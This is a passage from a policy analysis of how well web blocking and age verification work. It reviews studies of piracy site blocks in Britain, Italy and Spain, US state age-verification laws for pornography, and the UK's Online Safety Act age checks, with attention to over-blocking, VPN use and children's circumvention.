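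Later blocks of many sites had effects similar to Britain's. Marcus and colleagues report that, between 2019 and 2021, lawful viewing rose by 8.1% and 3.1% after two rounds of blocking in India and by 5.2% after one in Brazil. Accounts of the same research differ on whether users also moved to unblocked pirate sites. Marcus and colleagues say it found no consistent evidence that they did, while Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) says the blocks drove more users there. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes another study, which found that blocking domain names reduced internet traffic but did little for paid video services.

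It is unknown how long these effects last. Danaher and colleagues tracked them for only three months after each British round, and Marcus and colleagues found no study from the past five years with a rigorous estimate. They cite one study that estimated that British traffic to blocked sites fell by 89%, and press reports that illegal sports streams in Britain have more than doubled in three years. Both can be true, because the 89% figure covers only the sites on the blocking list.

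### Unrelated sites on the same server

Live football has pushed courts and regulators towards faster and cruder blocking. A pirated match loses most of its value when it ends, so a block that takes a week comes too late. Italy's Piracy Shield, which began in early 2024, gives internet providers 30 minutes to block any IP address or domain name a copyright owner submits, and nobody checks the request first.

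The regulator, AGCOM, keeps the list secret. In 2025 Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, in *90th Minute*, reconstructed it from a leaked copy, which they checked against two websites that show whether an address is blocked. By June 2025 the system had blocked 10,918 addresses and about 42,650 domain names. The researchers then searched for other domains that depended on blocked servers or names and found 7,114, of which 1,931 still responded. Of these, 510 were unrelated to streaming, 617 were related to it, and they couldn't classify the other 804. The 510 are 26% of the sites that responded and 45% of those they could classify. Address blocks caused 508 of the 510 errors, and domain-name blocks caused the other two.

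Only 131 addresses, about 1% of those still blocked, were behind the 508, so most address blocks did no damage that the researchers could detect. But where domains were harmed, the damage lasted about 320 days on average. Hosting companies recycle addresses, as Prado, one of the study's authors, explains, and Piracy Shield rarely lifts a block, so when a pirate gives up an address, the next customer to use it is blocked too. The victims included a car mechanic, a nunnery and 19 Albanian sites on a single address.

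Many pirates had moved by then. Of 6,630 blocked domain names whose history the researchers could trace, 4,039 (61%) later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. Evidence on whether blocking reduced piracy is mixed. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* covers a traffic analysis that suggested a reduction, while its *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* describes a limited effect on piracy rates.

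Blocking by domain name can also cut off legitimate services. In October 2024, a copyright owner requested a block on a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube relied on, and Italians lost both services for several hours.

Spain's blocks are briefer and affect far more sites. Under a court order of December 2024, providers block IP addresses linked to pirate streams during matches in LaLiga, the top football league. The non-profit Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) measures censorship through volunteers' internet connections. Its *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* covers January to June 2026, when 554,507 of 9.2 million popular domains (about 6%) were on blocked addresses at some point. For comparison, the worst of Britain's household filters wrongly blocked 0.6% of the pages its policy allowed.

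In a typical match hour, blocking between 4 and 20 IP addresses cut off more than 400,000 domains. The content delivery company Cloudflare accounted for 90% of the affected domains. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace carried 18,592 domains. The affected sites included Amnesty International's Irish site and the register that Australians use to bar themselves from gambling.

OONI's total includes some of the pirate sites LaLiga was targeting, which OONI didn't count separately. Even if there were as many of these as Italy blocked in 16 months, more than nine in ten of the affected domains would be unrelated. Cloudflare paid for part of the work and has fought the blocks in court, though OONI says it did the research independently and has published its data.

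LaLiga says the blocks work as intended. The blocks have also cut off the customer support forum of Movistar, whose parent company helped obtain the order (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*). Spain's Constitutional Court has declined to hear a challenge, and the blocks resumed with the new season (Camiña, 2026, *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*).

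Britain has had no notable reports of over-blocking from its piracy orders, according to Marcus and colleagues. The High Court asks copyright owners for technical evidence that a block will spare lawful sites, and its orders typically expire after two years. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that lawful sites are spared, because their owners may not notice a block, as with the household filters.

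A court that blocked nudification websites would have time for checks like these, because the sites don't depend on live events. It would also have good reason to block domain names rather than IP addresses, because many of the sites use Cloudflare and blocking their addresses could cause the same damage as in Spain.

### What pirates can switch to

Most of the success reported in the piracy studies consists of people moving to a lawful service that offers much the same thing. Of the people who admitted using illegal sources in a 2023 European Union survey that Marcus and colleagues cite, 61% also paid for lawful ones and 43% said lower prices might make them stop. Visits to pirate film sites in the EU fell from 2.6 per internet user per month in January 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023, which Marcus and colleagues attribute to cheaper and more widely available lawful films.

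Film pirates who lose a site can switch to a lawful service such as Netflix, but no lawful service sells nude images of real people who haven't agreed to them, and ordinary pornography doesn't show the classmate or colleague the user has in mind. People who lose a nudification site may therefore search harder for another one than film pirates do. Or they may be more likely to give up, since many are probably only curious. We can't tell which from the piracy studies, because the people in them always had a lawful alternative.

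People who pirate films also have to visit a site for each new film, and a court can order that site blocked. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need to return to the site they downloaded it from.

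## Age-verification laws for pornography in the United States

American age-verification laws require pornography sites themselves to check visitors' ages, and a site whose owner is abroad or willing to risk a fine can ignore the requirement. Britain's blocks on pirate sites didn't need the owners' cooperation because internet providers carried them out.

Louisiana's law took effect on 1 January 2023 and became the model for the other states' laws. It requires commercial websites where more than a third of the material is pornographic to check that visitors are at least 18, using government identification or a commercial checking service. A button marked "I am over 18" isn't enough. These laws generally exempt search engines, internet providers and web hosts, and most social networks fall below the one-third threshold.

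Age-verification laws for pornography were in force in 25 states by May 2026, with West Virginia's and Iowa's due to take effect that summer, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Free Speech Coalition, the pornography industry's trade body. *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State* (2026), a list kept by the privacy website State of Surveillance, included 27 states in late November.

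### The Texas ruling

Texas can fine a site up to $10,000 for each day it breaks the state's age-verification law, and up to $250,000 more if minors get in as a result. The Free Speech Coalition and several companies sued, and in June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*.

The justices disagreed about which test to apply. Adults have a constitutional right to see most pornography. Under "strict scrutiny", a state that restricts such speech must show that it chose the least restrictive way to reach its goal. The government faced that test when it hired Stark. This time the majority chose "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep this material from minors, that asking for proof of age is the ordinary way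 to enforce an age limit, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental.

The challengers argued that filters on children's devices would interfere less with adults, and that the law left out search engines and social networks. Thomas replied that the law could stand even if filters worked equally well or better, and that Texas didn't have to address the whole problem at once. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that some adults will give up lawful material because they don't want to identify themselves as viewers of it. She thought the law might pass strict scrutiny, but only if Texas had no less restrictive way to protect children.

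A state therefore no longer has to show that its age checks work better than a filter. Most of the evidence on how well the checks work comes from economists and other researchers.

### What the sites did

Pornhub, the largest pornography site, blocked all users, including adults, in 23 of the 25 states with these laws. It checks ages in Louisiana, and its owner, Aylo, argues that Ohio's law doesn't apply to it. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, share a Czech owner and kept operating without age checks. Florida has since sued them.

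Smaller sites mostly ignored the laws too. Researchers at Georgia Tech loaded the million most popular websites from locations in Texas, Georgia and New York and looked for age-checking companies' software. They found it on more than 1,500 sites loaded from Texas and Georgia, and on more than 500 loaded from New York, which had no such law. But compliance was low among sites that describe themselves as mainly for adults. The crawler could have missed checks that appear only after a visitor logs in.

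Many adults leave when a site checks their age. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offered 1,635 adults R-rated material behind different kinds of check. Of those who just had to tick a box, 99% did so, but only 23% to 27% completed a check that used government identification. That check therefore over-blocked about three-quarters of the adults who met it. The rate could differ among people looking for pornography, who may be more determined than volunteers in an experiment, or more embarrassed. *The Real Effect of State Age Verification Laws*, by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group with an interest in the question, puts the share of French adults willing to verify at under 2%.

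### Measuring time instead of visits

The best measurements come from *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), which uses 2022–2024 Comscore records from 554,866 computers and phones. Comscore logs the web use of people who agree to install its software, usually in return for something like a free program. It assigns each device to the place where its owner lives, so a visit made through a VPN still appears in the data and counts for the right state.

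The laws took effect at different times, which gave the researchers a comparison group. For each of 15 states, they took the 16 weeks before Pornhub's block and the eight weeks after it began, and compared devices there with devices in states that had no block during those weeks. In simplified form,

effect = (change in the blocked state) − (change in the comparison states over the same weeks)

Anything that alters viewing everywhere, such as a holiday, cancels out. The method assumes that viewing in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and in the 16 weeks before the blocks it changed in nearly the same way.

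In the second month, devices spent an average of 0.76 fewer minutes per week on Pornhub than they otherwise would have, a 54% fall from 1.40 minutes. The averages are low because two-thirds of the devices never visited a pornography site. Time on XVideos rose by about a third and on XNXX by about a fifth. Total time across the more than 200,000 pornography sites in the data fell by 8%.

Brown and colleagues sorted the 25 most used sites into those that restricted access, by blocking or by checking ages, and those that did neither. People had spent 4.68 minutes a week on these 25 sites, including 2.39 minutes (51%) on sites that restricted access.

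| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of time at all 25 sites | Share of time at restricting sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already at sites that ignored the law | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Persisted at restricting sites | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Moved from restricting sites to others | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

Nearly all the time that users shifted to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no sign of the shift to obscure sites outside the top 25 that critics of the laws had feared.

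### The net reduction

A simple formula connects these figures. Let U be total use before the law and R the part of it at restricting sites. After the law, a fraction p of R persists at the same sites, a fraction m moves elsewhere and a fraction q stops, so that p + m + q = 1. Use at the other sites, U − R, carries on as before. Total use is now

(U − R) + pR + mR = U − qR

and the net reduction, as a share of all use, is

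qR / U = (share of use at restricting sites) × (share of that use that stops)

With 51% and 21%, this gives about 10%. The same sum applies to any restriction that some providers ignore, including those on nudification sites.

The first factor limits the most total use could have fallen to 51%, even if every visitor to the restricting sites had given up pornography. The two factors also affect each other, because people who lose one site can easily move while its largest rivals stay open. If XVideos and XNXX had restricted access too, restricting sites would have accounted for more of the use, and fewer people would have had a familiar alternative. The British piracy blocks, which worked better against many sites than against one, suggest the same thing.

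The effects were steady over the eight weeks, but that is a short time, and they could still fade, as they often did with file sharing.

### How much of the rest was VPNs

Brown and colleagues attribute the 30% that persisted at restricting sites to VPNs. They inferred this rather than observing VPN use. A site that blocks a whole state should lose all its visitors there, and these sites didn't.

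For Pornhub, the inference is fairly strong. Some people may have opened the page announcing the block and left, or Comscore may have assigned some devices to the wrong state. But visits to that page should decline as people learn about the block, and the remaining time on the site did not. The results also barely changed when the researchers included only areas where they could be more certain of a device's state. Louisiana, one of the 15 states, is an exception because adults there can legally verify their age and enter the site.

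The evidence of VPN use is weaker for the other restricting sites. Pornhub kept about 0.64 of its 1.40 minutes, so the others must have kept about 0.77 of their 0.99, or 78%, which is a high share for sites that are supposed to be closed. Some of them check ages instead of blocking, so part of this time may come from adults who showed identification. Brown and colleagues expect that group to be tiny because Pornhub accounts for the "vast majority" of time at restricting sites, but by their own figures it accounts for 59%. They also classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, well after the data end. A site that began checking ages in 2025 would count as restricting, and all its ordinary visitors in 2024 would look like VPN users.

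Of every 100 hours spent at the top 25 sites, about 14 persisted at Pornhub, where VPN use is the obvious explanation, and about 16 at sites where other explanations are possible. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 10% figure. If some of those sites weren't really restricting access, the first factor in the formula is smaller and the second is larger, but their product is the same.

A survey by the website All About Cookies also suggests caution. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the people whom a site had asked to verify their age admitted getting around the check. The most common way was switching to a less regulated site, at 45%, compared with 22% for using a VPN. Brown and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with about three times as much time spent persisting as moving to other sites. Both findings could be right, since the survey counted people rather than time and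 covered more than pornography, but there is some tension between them.

### Adults, phones and private windows

The panel members are also volunteers who know that Comscore is tracking them. Only 13% of the devices were phones or tablets, whereas Pornhub says that 92% of its American visits come from phones. This gap matters less than it seems because the phones and tablets were used so heavily for pornography that they account for a little over half of the recorded minutes.

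Comscore also can't see private browsing, where much of this viewing presumably happens. A private window doesn't hide a user's location, so it can't get around a block, and Brown and colleagues see no reason for people to use it more after a law takes effect. As a check, they looked at use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine popular with privacy-minded people, and found no increase. They conclude that the missing data makes the results harder to generalise but doesn't bias the comparison between states. In every group they examined, total time fell by 15% or less.

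The most serious gap is that the panel contains no minors, the people the laws are meant to protect. Brown and colleagues offer two pieces of indirect evidence. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of their use continued at sites that restricted access. If teenagers resemble young adults, the laws affect them less than average. But viewing fell more on desktop computers in homes with children than in homes without, and some of the viewing on a family computer is probably the children's, which would mean the laws affect minors more.

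Both hints are weak evidence. The differences are only modestly significant (p = 0.045 and p = 0.026), and they come from a long list of subgroup comparisons, a few of which could produce such results by chance. The extra fall in homes with children could also be due to the parents rather than the children. Brown and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

Adults gave up about 10% of their time at the 25 sites. Because the laws were never meant to stop adults, this is over-blocking, not a measure of the laws' success. The laws' under-blocking, the share of minors' viewing that continues, is unknown, but it must include whatever minors see on social networks. Brown and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of teenagers who watch pornography deliberately, in which 38% watched it on social media every week, compared with 44% on pornography sites.

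### What search data can and cannot show

Other researchers have used Google searches, which are free and cover every state. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang, Listyg and colleagues compared each state that had a law with a blend of states that didn't, weighted to match the state's searches before the law. In the three months after the law, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for "vpn" rose by 23.6%. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same figures.

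The directions of the changes in searches are well supported. Lang and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and then reran the analysis 3,200 ways. Searches for Pornhub fell in 98% of the runs for that term, and searches for XVideos rose in 98.6% of theirs. VPN searches rose in only 81%, but every exception, for any term, came from runs that dated the law from its passage instead of from when it took effect.

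The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48.1% rise in searches for XVideos don't show that nearly everyone moved to XVideos, because the two percentages have different bases. Google scores searches for each term from 0 to 100, where 100 is that term's own peak, and gives no counts, so a point represents a different number of searches for each site. Lang and colleagues estimate that Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. If there were 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos, searches for Pornhub would fall by 153 and searches for XVideos would rise by 48. The net loss of 105 is about two-thirds of the loss calculated from Pornhub's figure alone.

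Even that isn't a total, because the two sites have about 40% of the market and many people reach a site by typing its address. Google also assigns each search to the user's apparent location, so a Texan with a VPN may drop out of the Texas figures and appear to have stopped. Nor does every search lead to viewing, since a person can search for Pornhub and find it blocked. Because these errors run in both directions, the close match between the 51% fall in searches and the 54% fall in time may be partly luck.

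Search data, unlike the time data, allow a comparison between an age check and a complete block. In Louisiana, where Pornhub checked ages and stayed open, searches for it fell by about 35 points, close to the 34-point average for all the states with laws. VPN searches showed no clear rise in Louisiana, but rose by 13 points across all the states with laws. One state is weak evidence, but it suggests that an age check can drive away about as many people as a complete block, and that fewer of them use a VPN.

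Brown and colleagues summarise two further studies with similar findings. Spencer's *Age Verification Laws, Firm Responses, and Porn Consumption* (2025) also used Google data, and found that interest fell in sites that complied and rose in sites that didn't. *Are You 18?* (2026), by Agarwal and colleagues, compared website traffic in five states with laws and ten without. It found that visits moved from complying to non-complying sites, and that total visits to 24 popular sites fell. Visits vary in length, however, so a count of them can't show how much viewing stopped.

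### Supporters and critics

Supporters often cite a larger number. Daily Citizen's *Pornhub Quits Texas Over Age Verification Law*, from the Christian group Focus on the Family, reports that the site's owners told CNN its traffic from Louisiana fell by 80% after the law. The article argues that the industry opposes these laws because losing visitors means losing advertising. That may well be true, but the 80% figure covers only one site and doesn't account for people who switched to another site or appeared to be in a different state.

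Supporters' better argument, which the Supreme Court accepted, is that shops already ask for identification before selling pornography, and nobody proposes to stop because some teenagers have older friends. Age checks also plausibly matter most for young children. More than half of American children in the 2023 survey said they had seen pornography before they were 13. A ten-year-old who finds that the one site he has heard of is blocked may give up, even if a seventeen-year-old would not. No study has tested this, and a child can still find XVideos with a search.

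In the All About Cookies survey, 79% of Americans supported age checks for adult content, but 85% said the current laws were too easy to get round.

Critics focus more on what adults lose. EFF (2026) argues that the laws do more harm than good, even to the young people they are meant to protect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) found that the most common systems make users either identify themselves or send a picture of their face to a company they may not know, although more private methods exist and are spreading.

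Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, tried to put the two sides on one scale. He reckons that there are about 25 adult viewers of pornography for every minor who views it deliberately. The law's benefits then exceed its costs only if

(share of minors deterred) / (share of adults deterred) > 25 × b/h

where b is the average benefit to an adult of watching and h is the average harm to a minor. Suppose that the law deters 10% of adults, borrowing Brown and colleagues' figure for time. If h is five times b, the law has to deter more than half of minors. If h is 20 times b, 12.5% is enough. Someone who thinks the harm to children is very large will therefore support even a leaky law, and since nobody has measured h, b or the share of minors deterred, the formula mostly shows where the disagreement lies.

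Ford also found that searches for "VPN" jumped by about 47% in the week of a block and faded over roughly 20 weeks, while searches for "free porn" stayed about 25% higher. Nobody needs to search for a VPN again after installing one, so the fading doesn't mean that people stopped using them. Biometric Update, a trade publication for the identity industry, complained in *Age verification for porn has unintended Constitutional costs* that he had fallen into "fairly well established traps" over VPNs.

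### Moving the check to the device

Utah tried to stop minors from using VPNs to avoid age checks by making sites responsible for under-age visitors who are physically in the state. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked that part of the law (KSL, *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*) on the ground that it unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states (Fisher, 2026, *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked*). By November the state was enforcing the ordinary age checks without the VPN rule (TechRadar, *Utah starts enforcing adult site age checks*).

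The main alternative is to check age once, on the phone or computer. The owner proves their age when setting up the device, which then signals to each site whether the user is an adult. A VPN would no longer get around the check, because it changes where a user seems to be but not what the device reports. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (2025), a conservative think tank, proposes device checks because Apple and Google together supply 99% of mobile systems. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, also wants them, so the idea has unusually broad support. Rogers (2025) describes a wave of state bills that would adopt it.

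The net-reduction formula gives a rough estimate of what device checks could add. Suppose they ended all the use that persisted at restricting sites, and half of that use moved elsewhere while half stopped, as happened with the rest. Half the use at restricting sites would then stop instead of 21%, and the net reduction would rise from about 10% to about 25%. That is optimistic, because people who went to the trouble of getting a VPN are probably the least likely to stop.

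Device checks wouldn't affect the other half of the market, because sites that ignore a state's law can also ignore a signal from a phone. Tech Policy Press cites the example of Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to track users. All the major browsers adopted it, but almost no sites honoured it because no law made them, and the standards bodies eventually dropped it. The alternative is for the device to block pornography sites that don't check ages. It would then need a web filter to decide which sites are pornographic, and the filter would make some mistakes.

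The device would also have to be one that the user can't easily change. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that each way around a check creates pressure to restrict something else, first VPNs, which companies use to connect their staff, and then computers that let their owners install any operating system. A proposed California law would extend age rules to Linux, a free operating system that volunteers help write and anyone can modify.

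## Age checks in Britain since July 2025

XVideos and XNXX ignored the American age-verification laws, but they check ages in Britain, as do all ten of the most popular pornography sites there. Britain therefore comes closer than any American state to showing what happens when a site's largest rivals also restrict access.

### What the law requires

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry pornography to keep it from under-18s. Sites that publish their own pornography had to comply from January 2025, and sites where users post it had to comply from 25 July 2025. The duty applies to a service whatever share of its content is pornographic, so a social network that allows pornography must also check ages, though it can wait until a user tries to open adult material. Search engines only have to minimise how much pornography children see.

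The check must be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, gives four criteria for this in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in laboratory tests, and robustness is how well it does so in real use, including when people try to fool it. Reliability means the method gives reproducible answers from trustworthy evidence, and fairness means it avoids bias against particular groups. Ofcom sets no maximum error rate.

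Ofcom's guidance lists seven age-check methods that could pass, and they don't include ticking a box or entering a date of birth. The shares below come from 19 pornography services and cover July to November 2025.

| Method | How it works | Share of completed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from a picture of the user's face | 68% |
| Email-based estimation | A company looks for adult uses of the address, such as a mortgage or utility account | 12% |
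| Mobile network check | The phone company confirms that the customer is an adult | 12% |
| Digital identity service | An app that already knows the user's age confirms it | 2% |
| Photo ID, credit card or open banking | A document, card issuer or bank supplies the proof | About 6% together |

Ofcom can demand information from a provider and can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. In the most serious cases it can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*.

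### Fines, and who complied

By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services. About 73% of those services had since added checks or blocked British users. Ofcom had fined seven providers, which ran 24 sites, a total of £4.38 million. The fines ranged from £50,000 to £1.35 million, well below the £18 million maximum.

Ofcom has continued to issue fines. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information, and the site has now added checks. *Age Verification Laws* (2026), a blog post by the face-recognition company CaraComp, reported in December that Ofcom had fined four providers £875,000. Ofcom (2026) also began investigating in September whether Pornhub's existing checks satisfy the law.

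Of the 100 most popular pornography sites, 41 checked ages in August 2025 and 64 did in June 2026. Another ten blocked British users, which left 26 open to anyone. But the number with checks has been falling since January 2026, because sites without them have climbed into the top 100 even as Ofcom has brought others into compliance.

Smaller sites comply much less. Ofcom grouped 226 pornography sites by their traffic before July 2025 and found checks on around 90% of the busier ones but on a quarter or fewer of the least visited. The price of the checks probably matters less than the visitors they drive away, especially for free sites that depend on advertising. The median service paid about six pence per check, and most of those that reported set-up costs put them in the tens of thousands of pounds, though Ofcom's sample contained few very small firms. A small site that waits for Ofcom to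 contact it before adding checks keeps its visitors in the meantime and may gain some from rivals that already have checks.

### The fall in visits

Pornhub reported a 77% fall in British visitors. To see where such visitors went, Ofcom used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for 58 sites that had either checked ages since about July 2025 or never done so. Visitor numbers fell sharply at the sites with checks. They stayed broadly stable on average at the sites without checks, but 10 of those 17 sites gained visitors, by between 8% and 365%. The largest percentage gains were at sites that previously had hardly any visitors. One site grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

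Ofcom then added up daily visitors to 21,269 adult sites, nearly the whole market, and found that the total fell by about a third between spring 2025 and January 2026. In the United States, where XVideos and XNXX stayed open, time on pornography sites fell by only 8%. The larger British fall fits the pattern of the piracy blocks.

The two figures measure different things, though, and the British one probably overstates how much viewing stopped. Similarweb counts a person once for each site and device they use. Someone who used to browse five sites and now proves their age to one of them shows up as four lost visitors, even if they watch as much as before. The data also miss people who switched on a VPN before opening the site. Nobody has published British measurements of viewing time like the American ones.

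Surveys suggest that adults have been watching less pornography since the checks began. Ofcom cites the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, which found that 47% of the adults it surveyed said they were watching less. People may well exaggerate this to a child-protection charity.

Ofcom now estimates that 2.2 million people a day use VPN apps, compared with 1.2 million before July 2025. On these figures, the increase has lasted. Ofcom had first reported that daily users doubled to about 1.5 million after July 2025 and fell to 900,000 by November, which made the rise look temporary, but it has since changed its data supplier. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, still gives the earlier numbers. Ofcom's data cover only phone apps and don't show users' ages or reasons for using a VPN.

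### What children's devices recorded

Adults account for most of this traffic, so it can't show whether the law protects children. Ofcom paid for a study of children's own browsing, which the American research lacks. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) tracked 701 children aged 8 to 14, chosen to represent British children who go online. With their parents' consent, software on their phones, tablets or computers logged every site they opened. Each child took part for 28 days between 9 October 2025 and 7 March 2026.

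Of the 701 children, 54 (8%) visited a pornography site at least once. The share was 5% at ages 8 to 9, 7% at 10 to 12 and 13% at 13 to 14. About half of the 54 only reached sites with age checks. The other half, 26 children or 4% of the panel, reached at least one site with no check and therefore most likely saw pornography. (Ofcom also says that 20% of boys and 6% of girls visited, which can't be right if the total is 8%.)

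A "visit" means that a site was open for at least one second, so a child who met an age check and left still counts. About 65% of visits lasted less than ten seconds, another 22% lasted between ten and thirty, and the median was five seconds. Ofcom thinks many children were moving quickly from site to site, looking for one that would let them in.

That may be so, but short visits are also common at sites with nothing to keep a child out.

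| Site | What a visitor sees before the check | Visits under 10 seconds | Visits over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | A blank page | 41% | 15% |
| XVideos | Clear pictures | 38% | 6% |
| xHamster | The opening of a video | 62% | 4% |
| Stripchat | Blurred pictures | 67% | 0% |
| Unchecked site A | No check | 58% | 4% |
| Unchecked site B | No check | 75% | 2% |

The two sites without age checks had some of the highest shares of five-second visits in the table, so a visit that short doesn't show that a check worked. Some of these visits probably came from pop-up advertisements that the child closed, and others may have come from children who didn't like what they found. Pornhub, which showed nothing until a visitor passed its check, had the largest share of long visits, although 15% of its 67 visits is only about ten. In February 2026, when it stopped accepting new British users,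 it also put some non-pornographic content on its front page, which may have kept a few children there longer.

Better evidence of deterrence comes from five children who also took part in an earlier round, before Pornhub checked ages, and visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more pornography sites in the second round. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes in a month on Pornhub in the first round and visited no other pornography site. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one that had no age check. Five children are too few to represent the country, and they had also grown older between rounds. Ofcom recruited the second panel differently and doesn't compare the full results, so the study can't show whether fewer children see pornography than before.

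One child made 1,441 visits, on 23 of the 28 days, to seven sites of drawn and animated pornography, none of which checked ages. Ofcom counted the child in the 8% but left the visits out of the totals, because they accounted for more than half of the time that all the children spent on pornography sites. Leaving out an extreme case makes sense for an average, but here it also lowers the share of visits that went to unchecked sites from 47% to 28%. The effect on time is larger. A footnote puts the child's total at almost 16 hours, but the report's daily average of 83 minutes gives about 32 over 23 days, and only the longer figure is more than half of the children's time. Using that figure, leaving out the child lowers unchecked sites' share of time from about two-thirds to about a quarter.

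On iPhones, switching on a VPN turned the tracking software off, and the study didn't cover games consoles or some cheap tablets and laptops. Children may also behave better when they know someone is watching, at least at first. And a count of pornography sites leaves out pornography on social networks. In BMG Research's survey, 40% of the teenagers who had recently seen explicit material came across it while scrolling, and 25% had searched for it.

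Search engines made sites without age checks easy to find. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% came straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom searched Google for pornography in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. Bing's share, which Ofcom measured a little differently, was 54%. Google and Microsoft have agreed to work with Ofcom on the problem.

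### How children get round the checks

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got round an age check at least once, and another 14% had tried and failed.

The 39% includes checks that the Act doesn't accept, so it is weaker evidence against the Act than it appears. Over half of the children had met a tick box or a request for their date of birth, while 26% had met facial age estimation and 17% a request for government ID. Among those who got past a check by pretending to be someone older, the most common method was a false date of birth, and only 11% had used a relative's identification. In a separate Ofcom survey that asked 13- to 17-year-olds about the stronger checks alone, 16% said they knew how to get round them and 5% said they had done so in the past year. The true figure is probably higher than 5%, because children may not admit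 this to a researcher, especially when a parent has just handed them the survey.

Much of what the children wanted was games, chat and social media. BMG Research also asked whether they wanted adult content, which included violent material. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of how many children used each route to reach adult content.

| What the child did | Share of all 11- to 17-year-olds | Of these, for adult content | Share of all children, for adult content |
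|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a service because it had no check | 37% | 21% | 8% |
| Chose a service because its check was easy | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| Pretended to be someone older | 24% | 20% | 5% |
| Used tools that change their apparent location | 10% | 35% | 4% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added. The last two are also too low because they cover only the most recent occasion. Still, choosing a laxer service seems to be at least as common as defeating a check, which matches what the children's devices recorded. A stronger check at Pornhub would not prevent the behaviour in the first two rows.

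Ofcom reports that 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds have used a VPN, but that survey included only people who had looked at pornography online. In BMG Research's national sample the figure was 31%. The most common reason children gave for using a VPN was privacy, and only 22% of users said they wanted to reach age-restricted services. Among current users, 43% said a parent paid for the VPN.

BMG Research found that 56% of children who had used a VPN had got past an age check, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. Age explains only part of the gap. The rest isn't necessarily due to VPNs, because children who install one are probably also more likely to lie about their date of birth.

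### How often the checks are wrong

Ofcom's report gives neither an under-blocking rate (the share of children passed) nor an over-blocking rate (the share of adults refused) for any method. On the services Ofcom studied, an average of 58% of people who completed a check passed as adults. The remaining 42% includes both children whom the check rightly refused and adults who looked too young, so it isn't an error rate.

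Facial estimation has the most obvious problem, because a face doesn't change much on an eighteenth birthday. Ofcom's answer is a "challenge age", the same idea as a shop asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The software passes only people who look comfortably older than 18 and sends everyone else to a second check. If the software's guesses scatter around a person's true age in a normal (bell-shaped) curve, then

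share of people who pass = 1 − Φ((c − a) / s)

where a is the person's true age, c is the age the software must estimate before it lets someone through, s is the typical size of its errors in years, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. Suppose, as an invented example, that s is 2.5 years.

| True age | Pass if the limit is 18 | Pass if the challenge age is 21 |
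|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12% | 1% |
| 17 | 34% | 5% |
| 19 | 66% | 21% |
| 25 | More than 99% | 95% |

Raising the challenge age to 21 keeps out most of the 17-year-olds who would otherwise have passed, but sends four in five 19-year-olds to the second check. Just under two-thirds of the services that used facial estimation had set a challenge age, most often 21. Almost all the pornography services had one, but four of the five social networks that put adult material behind an age check and used facial estimation did not.

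Companies may know little about how often their age checks fail. Four dating apps reported that, of the users who passed their checks between July and November 2025, they later identified fewer than 0.04% as under 18. Yet in a panel that tracks people's devices, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds opened at least one of the three biggest dating apps in December 2025, the same share as before the checks. They spent an average of between one and four hours on each app that month, which suggests that at least some got past the age check. The panel had only 118 teenagers of that age in December, so the 12% represents about 14 of them. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the companies' figure unless the apps rarely identify children who are already using them. The apps have since begun to add challenge ages and tests that a live person is in front of the camera.

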